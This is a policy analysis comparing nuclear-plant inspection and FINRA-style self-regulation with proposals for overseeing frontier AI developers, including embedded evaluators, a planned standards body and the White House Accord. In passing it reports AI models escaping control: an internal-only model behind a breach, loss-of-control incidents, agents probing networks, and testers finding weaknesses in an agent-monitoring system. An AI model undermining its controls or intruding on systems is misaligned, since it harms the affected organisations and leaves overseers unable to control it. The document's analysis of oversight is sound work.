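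START is a better model for the United States and China than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because each side inspected the other on equal terms. However, it covered missiles, which are large and easy to count, and it took nine years to negotiate. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that governments also needed more than a decade after the Second World War to create the IAEA.

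States without nuclear weapons were also offered civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting inspectors. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in 1953 as part of "Atoms for Peace", a plan to share the technology, and the treaty later promised its members access to it. An AI agreement could offer smaller countries chips or the use of frontier models, much as Altman suggested to the G7 in June 2026. That would not persuade the United States or China, which already have both. Each could offer the other only assurance that it was keeping to the same limits, and they would first have to agree on limits worth inspecting.

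## Peer review and resident inspectors at US nuclear plants

The federal regulator, the NRC, keeps inspectors at every US nuclear power plant, and the plants' owners send their own engineers to examine one another's plants. Both groups judge whether staff run the plants safely, whereas IAEA inspectors look for missing nuclear material. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something similar to the US system for AI developers, with outside evaluators working inside each company.

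### What the Kemeny Commission found

After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. In October 1979, the commission reported that the equipment had been good enough to keep the accident minor if people had not made mistakes. But it did not blame only the operators, because their training had barely prepared them for a serious accident, their written procedures were confusing, and more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

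The industry had also missed a warning. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators had also wrongly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, so no harm followed. An engineer at the manufacturer wanted the company to alert other owners, but no alert had reached Three Mile Island's operators by the time of the accident there 18 months later.

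The commission was just as critical of the NRC. The NRC concentrated on licensing new plants and on sudden, large accidents such as a break in the largest pipe. It paid much less attention to how people ran the plants, and it had no good system for learning from small failures. The commission concluded that the NRC could not ensure an acceptable level of safety with its existing organisation and attitudes. The commission also told the industry to set its own standards and arrange independent evaluations.

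Plant owners were already planning to do this. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, and every company that ran a commercial reactor joined. They feared that another accident at any plant could close every plant, and they hoped to avoid harsher regulation.

### An INPO evaluation

INPO evaluates each plant about every two years. A team of roughly 20 people studies the plant's records and then spends about two weeks there. Some are INPO employees, and others are engineers and managers on loan from other companies. They watch shifts in the control room, follow maintenance crews and observe operators handling an emergency in a simulator. They judge the plant against the industry's best practice, which is stricter than the legal minimum. An evaluator might note that an operator saw an unexpected reading and carried on without asking about it.

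The team presents its findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive, and the company has to explain how it will fix each problem. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It does not publish the rating or the report, but NRC staff may read the report.

Once a year the chief executives meet in private and see how their plants compare. The political scientist Joseph Rees interviewed people across the industry for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), which describes how uncomfortable this is for executives near the bottom. There is also a financial penalty, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the plant owners jointly own, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. The extra premium is small compared with a reactor's earnings, so the embarrassment probably matters more.

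Rees took his title from a common view in the industry that each company was hostage to the worst operator among them. A badly run plant in one state could turn voters against reactors everywhere, so other companies had good reason to interfere in how it was run. Secrecy made this interference easier to accept, because a manager could admit a weakness without reading about it in the newspaper. The drawback is that people who live near a plant cannot see its rating.

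Peer pressure also had limits, as Rees shows with the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised Peach Bottom for years, but its owner changed little until the NRC shut the plant in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

### Resident inspectors and the four colours

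The NRC began stationing resident inspectors at plants in 1978, and most sites have at least two. They walk through the plant, check equipment and question staff. The NRC moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. Before the 2025 overhaul, the NRC's rules required a plant to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The plant also had to provide an office and was not allowed to warn its staff that an inspector was coming.

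In 2000 the NRC began grading plants by colour. Some grades come from figures the plant reports, such as how often the reactor has shut down unexpectedly. Others come from problems inspectors find, which the NRC grades by how much they raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. The last column is for a plant with one result worse than green.

| Colour | Unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | Added yearly chance of core damage | What the NRC does |
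|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 or fewer | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Routine inspections only |
| White | More than 3, up to 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors check that the company has found and fixed the cause |
| Yellow | More than 6, up to 25 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A larger inspection looks for wider causes, including the attitudes of staff and managers |
| Red | More than 25 | More than 1 in 10,000 | A team examines how the whole plant is run, and senior officials consider issuing orders |

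The NRC publishes the colours, and several white results can count as much as a yellow one. Under the action matrix, the table that links results to responses, the NRC must then examine the plant more closely. But no colour closes a plant automatically, because officials must first decide that its performance is unacceptable.

### Fewer accidents, and several possible reasons

American plants have improved greatly since 1979. The NRC counted 2.38 significant events per reactor in 1985 and 0.10 in 1997. The typical plant could produce about 63% of its maximum output in 1980 and almost 90% in 2000, which suggests less was going wrong.

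It is hard to say how much of this INPO achieved. Every operator joined, so there are no similar plants without peer review for comparison. Over the same years, the NRC wrote new rules, companies built better simulators and control rooms, and some of the worst plants closed. About half of the reactors also passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold power on the open market, and the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that safety improved after these sales.

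The absence of another meltdown since Three Mile Island is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since that accident. If the risk were one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be about 64%. If the risk were three times as high, the chance would still be about 26%.

### Davis-Besse, 2002

In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that acid leaking from the reactor had eaten a hole about the size of a football through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a lining less than a centimetre thick was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water. The acid had been corroding the lid for several years.

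During those years the plant had resident inspectors, visits from INPO and green results, but none of the NRC's figures measured corrosion of the lid. Inspectors knew in 2000 that acid had collected there but did not recognise how serious it was. Rust particles kept clogging filters inside the building, and staff changed the filters more often without finding the source of the rust.

The NRC also gave the plant more time. In August 2001, after other plants had found cracks in similar lids, the NRC asked for inspections by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then agreed to let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced the decision. FirstEnergy later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution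 and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

Inspectors with an office at the plant and a legal right to go anywhere in it missed a hole in its most important component. Their access let them see the evidence, but they also needed to understand it and be willing to impose a costly shutdown.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants each frontier developer to give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He sees this as the step that would let others verify any promise to slow down. He cites banking as a precedent, since some supervisors work inside the banks they oversee, but the NRC's access rule is a closer match.

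Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic has come closer to what it promised. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. The six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or details of how the models are built, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported. Anthropic is also encouraging its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level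 access*.

METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November. These reviews don't yet show how much the new access helps, because METR had published similar ones for a year without it.

OpenAI chose a more limited arrangement with four organisations, which it named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training (ITPro, *OpenAI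 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

This is well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. The blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first task on Amodei's list.

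OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has already agreed with Transluce to plan a longer assessment in early 2027. Even the limited version improves on June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what it published. Short visits can also be useful. In October, METR reported that two researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses.

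### Who chooses, pays and can silence them

| | NRC resident inspector | INPO team | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The NRC | INPO | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each person it sends |
| Who pays | Plants, through compulsory fees | Member companies | METR accepts no payment | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
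| Who sees the findings | The public sees most of them | The company, other chief executives in part, and the NRC | The public, after any redactions | The public, after any redactions and without results on internal-only models |
| Who can order a halt | The NRC | The NRC | Only Anthropic | Only OpenAI |

The weakest point at both companies is that they choose their own evaluators. A developer can pick a lenient evaluator or decline to invite a harsh one back. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to screen people who will handle its secrets, but a government office that already decides who may see classified material could do the security check instead. The company would then have no way to exclude someone merely for being critical.

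The nuclear case shows that inspectors can take money from the companies they inspect and still be independent, because a plant must pay the NRC's fees whether or not it likes the findings. METR avoids the conflict of interest by refusing payment from the companies it evaluates, and it raised commitments of about $71 million from donors in the six months to August. But donors may lose interest, and few other evaluators could raise as much.

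Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators that hold shares in it or depend on it financially. But Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on the fee, but it would still have a reason not to embarrass a partner. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

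Anthropic has given up more control than OpenAI over what outside evaluators publish. It cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may publicly dispute those redactions. Reuters reported in the article carried by NDTV that both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators published. Anthropic still requires evaluators on the lowest of its three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, to get its approval before publishing.

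OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information, and Transluce may say if the removal seriously affected its conclusions. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger problem, because one was behind most of the Hugging Face breach. If Transluce found the same tendencies in such a model now, it could tell a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report, but not the public.

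The terms also make it harder for Apollo to learn from OpenAI's staff. Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. thezvi also reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during work with outsiders. Whether or not those dismissals were justified, an employee who knows about them will hesitate to speak to an evaluator. Federal law protects nuclear workers from retaliation when they raise safety concerns with the NRC.

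Companies have good reason to want some delay and secrecy. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, as software companies do when researchers find a flaw. Evaluators can also have security problems. METR disclosed two incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, although it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive.

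Better terms would not solve the problem inspectors had at Davis-Besse. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face breach, admitted that there were no good methods for understanding what many agents working together are trying to do. The investigators had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. A permanent team would at least have time to learn what normal behaviour looks like.

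### Where the comparison with nuclear plants holds

Nuclear utilities seldom competed with each other when they founded INPO. Most had a monopoly in their own area, so an Ohio utility whose engineer learned how a Georgia plant trained its staff could not take that plant's customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, and their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Amodei also has an interest in the pace of development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

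Hausman's finding suggests that competition need not rule out outside review, but competition probably does rule out visits by rivals' engineers. A neutral evaluator could do part of the same job. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could build on this by privately showing the four chief executives how their companies compared.

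AI developers, like nuclear operators, use technology similar enough for them to learn from each other. Most American reactors came from four manufacturers, so lessons from the 1977 incident could have helped the operators at Three Mile Island. Among AI developers, Anthropic looked for intrusions by its own models only after OpenAI had disclosed one. But a reactor runs for decades, while a developer may replace its best model within months, so an evaluation every two years would mostly describe models the company no longer used.

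Plant owners also share the cost of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if damage from one reactor exceeds its own insurance, the owners of all the others must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. AI developers have no such arrangement, and some might gain customers from a rival's disaster. But they do share the political consequences. The Hugging Face breach brought demands for stricter rules on the whole industry, and Amodei wrote that every developer should act as if it had happened to them. A compulsory fund like the nuclear one would give them a financial reason to do so, and the fund's insurer could charge more to a company that evaluators rated badly.

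The biggest difference is that an American company needs a licence from the NRC to run a reactor, and the NRC can suspend it. No federal agency licenses frontier models, and the auditors promised in the White House Accord will not have that power. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reported that the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit may punish a company for what has already happened, but it is a slow way to respond when an evaluator finds something alarming during a training run.

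Amodei does not want to rely on voluntary access permanently, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. Congress could start with the NRC's access rule, which is a few paragraphs long. Congress would also have to specify who appoints the evaluators and which official they can call if a company will not stop a dangerous run.

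## Self-regulation: brokers, the White House Accord and the planned AI standards body

INPO can embarrass the managers of a badly run nuclear plant, but only the government can close it. FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers, has more power. It writes binding rules for its members, fines those who break them and can expel a firm from the business. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to set up a similar body for AI. In the meantime, six companies have promised under the White House Accord to police themselves.

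### How FINRA regulates a broker

Federal law requires almost every firm that trades shares for the American public to join FINRA. More than 3,000 firms belong, and their fees pay for its work. FINRA inspects each firm every one to four years, depending on how risky it considers the firm, and can demand documents and testimony. Anyone who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry.

Suppose an inspector finds that a broker has traded constantly in a retired customer's account to earn commissions. FINRA's lawyers can bring a case before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine the broker, make him repay the customer, suspend him or ban him for life. He can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court. Big firms usually settle. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to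 pay a $57 million fine, FINRA's largest up to then, over misleading information and system failures, among other things.

FINRA regulates itself less than the word "self-regulation" suggests. It needs the SEC's approval for its rules, and the SEC can also change them on its own initiative. FINRA's board has 12 governors from outside the industry and 10 from within it (Thomas 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). As head of the SEC in the 1930s, William O. Douglas compared the government's role to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, describes how the SEC has since taken over more and more of the decisions.

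### Madoff, Stanford and the Nasdaq dealers

Bernard Madoff ran a brokerage that belonged to FINRA and, before 2007, to its predecessor, NASD. He had also chaired the Nasdaq stock market. From the same company he ran a fraudulent investment business, paying old clients with new clients' money and sending clients statements of trades he had never made. When he confessed in December 2008, the statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist.

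Inspectors from NASD and FINRA had visited Madoff's brokerage at least every other year since 1989. A committee appointed by FINRA's board reported in 2009 that FINRA had no legal authority over investment advisers, but that its inspectors had come across facts they should have pursued. The SEC did have that authority, but its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never investigated them competently.

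The same committee examined the case of Allen Stanford, who sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources warned FINRA's predecessor about the certificates, but its staff could regulate only securities and doubted that the certificates qualified. An AI body could make a similar mistake if its rules covered only models on sale. Such rules would miss the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI never meant to release.

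An earlier scandal involved the members' own profits. Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar, but in 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that dealers almost never used odd eighths for 70 of the 100 heavily traded shares they studied. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC concluded in 1996 that NASD had failed to police the dealers, and made it promise to spend another $100 million on enforcement. The dealers paid investors about $1 billion to settle claims that they had fixed prices.

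FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so outsiders can check its work. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used these records to find that about 7% of American financial advisers had a history of misconduct, and that these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The findings reflect poorly on FINRA, but nobody could do a comparable study of INPO because it keeps its ratings secret.

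### Alpine Securities and the limits on private power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not hand government power to a private body unless a public agency keeps the final say. A small brokerage in Utah used the doctrine to challenge FINRA's harshest penalty.

In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities for taking customers' money through improper fees, including $5,000 a month per account. While Alpine was appealing within FINRA, FINRA accused the firm of violating a cease-and-desist order and began a fast-track case to expel it immediately, which led Alpine to sue.

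In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the case. Otherwise Alpine would probably have gone out of business before any public official decided whether FINRA was right. The ruling was preliminary and concerned only this kind of expulsion, so FINRA kept its other powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

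The doctrine also applies to rules. In 2022 another appeals court struck down the law that gave a private regulator authority over horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not change the regulator's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks.

A private AI regulator could therefore probably test models and order extra monitoring, with a right of appeal, but a government official would have to review any decision to take a model off the market. That review could take too long in an emergency. Thomas would give the private body the inspections and lighter penalties, and leave suspensions and large fines to its government supervisor. This division is sensible because the supervisor could act at once, without first reviewing the private body's decision.

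Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas has written a paper on whether a FINRA for AI would survive constitutional challenges. In the abstract, published in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), he accepts that there is a serious case for delegating power to private experts. But he calls the case incomplete, because self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and its advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers. A purely voluntary body uses no government power, so it avoids those barriers but cannot compel anyone.

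### From Hassabis's essay to a plan without a supervisor

Thomas first proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in a policy paper in June. The proposal that attracted attention was Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. His standards body would identify frontier models by their scores on a set of tests, updated perhaps every quarter, rather than by computing power, as state laws do. The body would at first consult developers about the tests, then build secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, it could coordinate a slowdown among the companies.

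Hassabis said he had heard "very positive" signals from the administration and wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei wanted a stronger body, a government agency that could block a release from its first day, which Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) compared to the Federal Aviation Administration.

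Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator, modelled on FINRA, that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, and the federal plan stalled.

The companies went ahead anyway, and CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported in mid-September that OpenAI had confirmed the three were working on it. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they meant to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic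 plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In early December there was still no public sign that it had launched.

The table compares FINRA with this plan and with Thomas's design for a supervised AI body, which would need an act of Congress.

| | FINRA | Thomas's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
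|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokerages | Compulsory for American developers with a model trained on 10^26 operations or more | Three founders; nothing obliges others to join |
| Funding | Members' fees | A levy on companies that provide computing power | Not announced, though Hassabis wanted mostly industry money |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspensions, lifetime bans and expulsion | Extra tests and monitoring; the supervisor could also fine developers and suspend models | Not announced |
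| Government supervision | The SEC approves rules and hears appeals | An agency built around part of CAISI would approve rules and hear appeals | None planned |

Like FINRA, the planned body has industry expertise, but it lacks the features that make brokers obey FINRA. If it told Google that a new model had failed a test, Google could presumably release the model anyway or leave the body. The founders might write penalties into a contract that courts could enforce, but it would not bind companies that had not signed it.

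Even Amodei and Altman do not seem to think voluntary action is enough. On 30 November both again called for tighter rules on advanced AI, according to Grande (2026).

### Speed, pay and rivalry

Supporters' first argument for self-regulation is speed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. A year earlier, the same newspaper had published a case for abolishing FINRA, on the grounds that such bodies are opaque and unaccountable.

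Pay is a more concrete argument for a private regulator. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so CAISI's whole budget of $10 million would pay for about ten, with nothing left for computers. Congress could let a government agency pay that much, but Thomas points out that it does not, whereas it has repeatedly set up private regulators with their own income.

Supporters also think competition would keep the members honest. Each company wants inspectors to look hard at its rivals, and will accept a safety rule more readily if everyone else has to follow it too. Lawfare called this the collective action problem at the heart of AI risk. The argument works when a rule hurts some companies more than others, because at least one member then gains from enforcing it, but not when every member profits from leniency, as the Nasdaq dealers did. Frontier developers would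 all save money if the body ignored models they used only internally, so outsiders should probably watch the body most closely on that issue.

Another reply to fears of industry control is that the industry already has a lot of influence. *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that technology companies now shape policy through opaque lobbying, and that a supervised body would replace this with a formal public process. Expecting it to replace lobbying is optimistic, since stockbrokers belong to FINRA and still lobby Congress.

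### Who writes the rules, and who pays for the tests

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them. If the founders adopted a testing programme that cost $50 million per model, the expense would be minor for a company that spends billions on computing, but it might stop a smaller rival from releasing anything. The founders could also choose tests that suit how their own models work. If passing later became a condition of selling in the United States, three companies would have helped decide who could compete with them.

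Hassabis's framework answers part of Gomez's objection by exempting models behind the frontier, so the cost would fall mainly on companies that can afford it. But someone has to decide where the frontier is, and Thomas would leave that to the government supervisor because existing members would want to draw the line to their own advantage. He would also have members elect the industry's board representatives, instead of giving each company a seat, and put independent governors in the majority. Gomez's objection is strongest against the body the three companies are planning, which has no supervisor to hear a smaller company's complaint.

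The Council on Foreign Relations specialists compare industry funding of AI evaluators with how credit-rating agencies were paid. Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and an agency that gave a low rating could lose the next job to a competitor. The official inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

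A private AI regulator could avoid this problem if companies could not choose their evaluator, because then they could not shop for a lenient one. FINRA's members fund it, but they cannot switch to another regulator. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists would go further and divide the work by who pays for it. Standards would be written only with money from outside the industry, while the companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Their principle is attractive, but outside money is scarce, as CAISI's budget shows. Thomas's levy on computing power would be easier to sustain. The law would set its upper and lower limits, so the industry could not cut off the regulator's funding after an unwelcome decision.

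Whether other countries would accept the results is less clear. Frazier thinks they may trust an independent system more than one run solely by the US government. The Council on Foreign Relations specialists expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards. Both could be right. Other countries might accept a body that answers to neither Washington nor the companies, but nobody has proposed a convincing way to fund one.

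### When rivals agree to slow down

A body run by competitors also risks breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Suppose three developers agree not to start a large training run for six months. Customers would wait longer for better models, and no company would have to worry about a rival overtaking it. A court could treat this like an agreement between factories to cut production, which is illegal whatever the motive.

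Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a case against a society of engineers whose code of ethics stopped members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this argument, saying that Congress had already chosen competition and that judges could not make an exception for a profession in which competition might be dangerous.

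Common safety tests carry less antitrust risk than a joint pause, since courts generally accept standards that competitors set through a fair process. Courts are much stricter when someone rigs the process. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring brought 230 people to a standards meeting to vote against plastic pipe. They won by 394 votes to 390, but a maker of plastic pipe sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A smaller AI developer could bring a similar case if the founders of the planned authority adopted a test that kept it out of the market without a good technical reason.

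FINRA is much better protected from antitrust law because the SEC supervises it. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that investors could not use antitrust law to challenge the fixed commissions in stock exchange rules, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of those commissions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made their body quicker to start by giving up on federal oversight, but lost the best legal argument for letting it coordinate anything important. The 2015 law on cyber threats exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange warnings, but that exemption would not cover an agreement about the pace of training.

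The companies have some safer choices. Each can pause on its own, as OpenAI did in August 2026, as long as it has not agreed to do so with the others. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, although a favourable answer would not stop a private company from suing for three times its losses. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exemption for safety coordination. He suggests that, until it does, the president use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 emergency-powers law, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that would be exempt. Either exemption should be narrow. It could let companies agree, with officials present, on tests and on pausing a dangerous training run, while agreements on prices or customers stayed illegal.

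### The Accord's four layers and first deadlines

Since the planned authority has not opened, the White House Accord is the main American self-regulatory arrangement that companies have joined. Its signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing".

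iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report, lists the layers. Each company promises internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and an internal team to run them. It also promises to work with independent outside auditors, and to set up an independent committee to oversee the teams. An engineer who noticed a model probing another company's network would, in principle, tell the internal team. The auditor would check whether the team had dealt with it, and the committee would hear if it had not.

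The Accord had no dates until officials met the six companies on 3 December. CNA and *EUA*, a report in Brazil's Folha de Pernambuco, give the terms of the White House statement.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when they will introduce controls in critical areas, including cyber and biological security |
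| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The order is awkward because the auditors are due a month before the companies have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably check. There are also no standards yet for the audits themselves, although the companies agreed that they were important. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) noted that the "critical areas" had not been fully defined, so an auditor hired in December could start without a clear scope.

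The companies will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum. In May, neither xAI nor Nvidia was a member of the Forum, while Amazon and Microsoft were members but did not sign the Accord. So the companies that work out the details may not be the same ones that signed the Accord.

Faisal (2026) pointed out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the Accord also has no penalties for missing a deadline. Public accounts of the Accord mention no capability that would oblige a company to stop, no duty to publish an audit or warn the victim of an intrusion, and no definition of an independent auditor. American accountants largely supervised themselves until Enron collapsed in 2001, after which Congress created a board to register and inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The planned Standards Authority might certify AI auditors, but three of its founders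 are companies that those auditors would examine.

Amodei called the Accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei's description is more accurate. The four layers are reasonable and a statute could easily adopt them, but for now each company will decide how demanding they are.

### The Super Intelligence Force

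The officials who met the companies belong to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its chairman, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, ran the SEC during Trump's first term, so he has supervised FINRA and knows better than most officials what a self-regulatory body needs from a government.

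Safety is only part of the Force's work, because Trump also told it to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline. The Force has asked the president's council of scientific advisers to report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

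The Force can call the companies to another meeting in February and ask which of them have hired auditors. It has no announced power to inspect a model or punish a company that has done nothing. Its members could recommend legislation, and the Accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations". As a modest first step, the Force could publish a list of which companies had met each deadline, which would require no new powers.

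### Could the FTC enforce the Accord?

Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, noted on the day of the signing that the agreement raised questions about enforcement. The Accord is not a law, so the FTC cannot enforce it, but the agency can still act against a company that deceives its customers about what it does.

Privacy Shield is a useful precedent. Between 2016 and 2020, American companies could join this voluntary scheme by promising to protect Europeans' personal data. A company that claimed to take part but did not was deceiving the public. The FTC brought dozens of cases under Privacy Shield and an earlier scheme, mostly against firms that falsely claimed to be certified.

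If one of the six companies announced that an outside auditor monitors all its models when it had not hired one, the FTC would have a fairly simple case, provided customers had relied on the claim. The case would be much weaker if the company had hired an auditor who visited twice and asked no difficult questions, because the company would have done roughly what it promised. A company that says it "aims to" hold a committee meeting has arguably not broken a promise if it never holds one.

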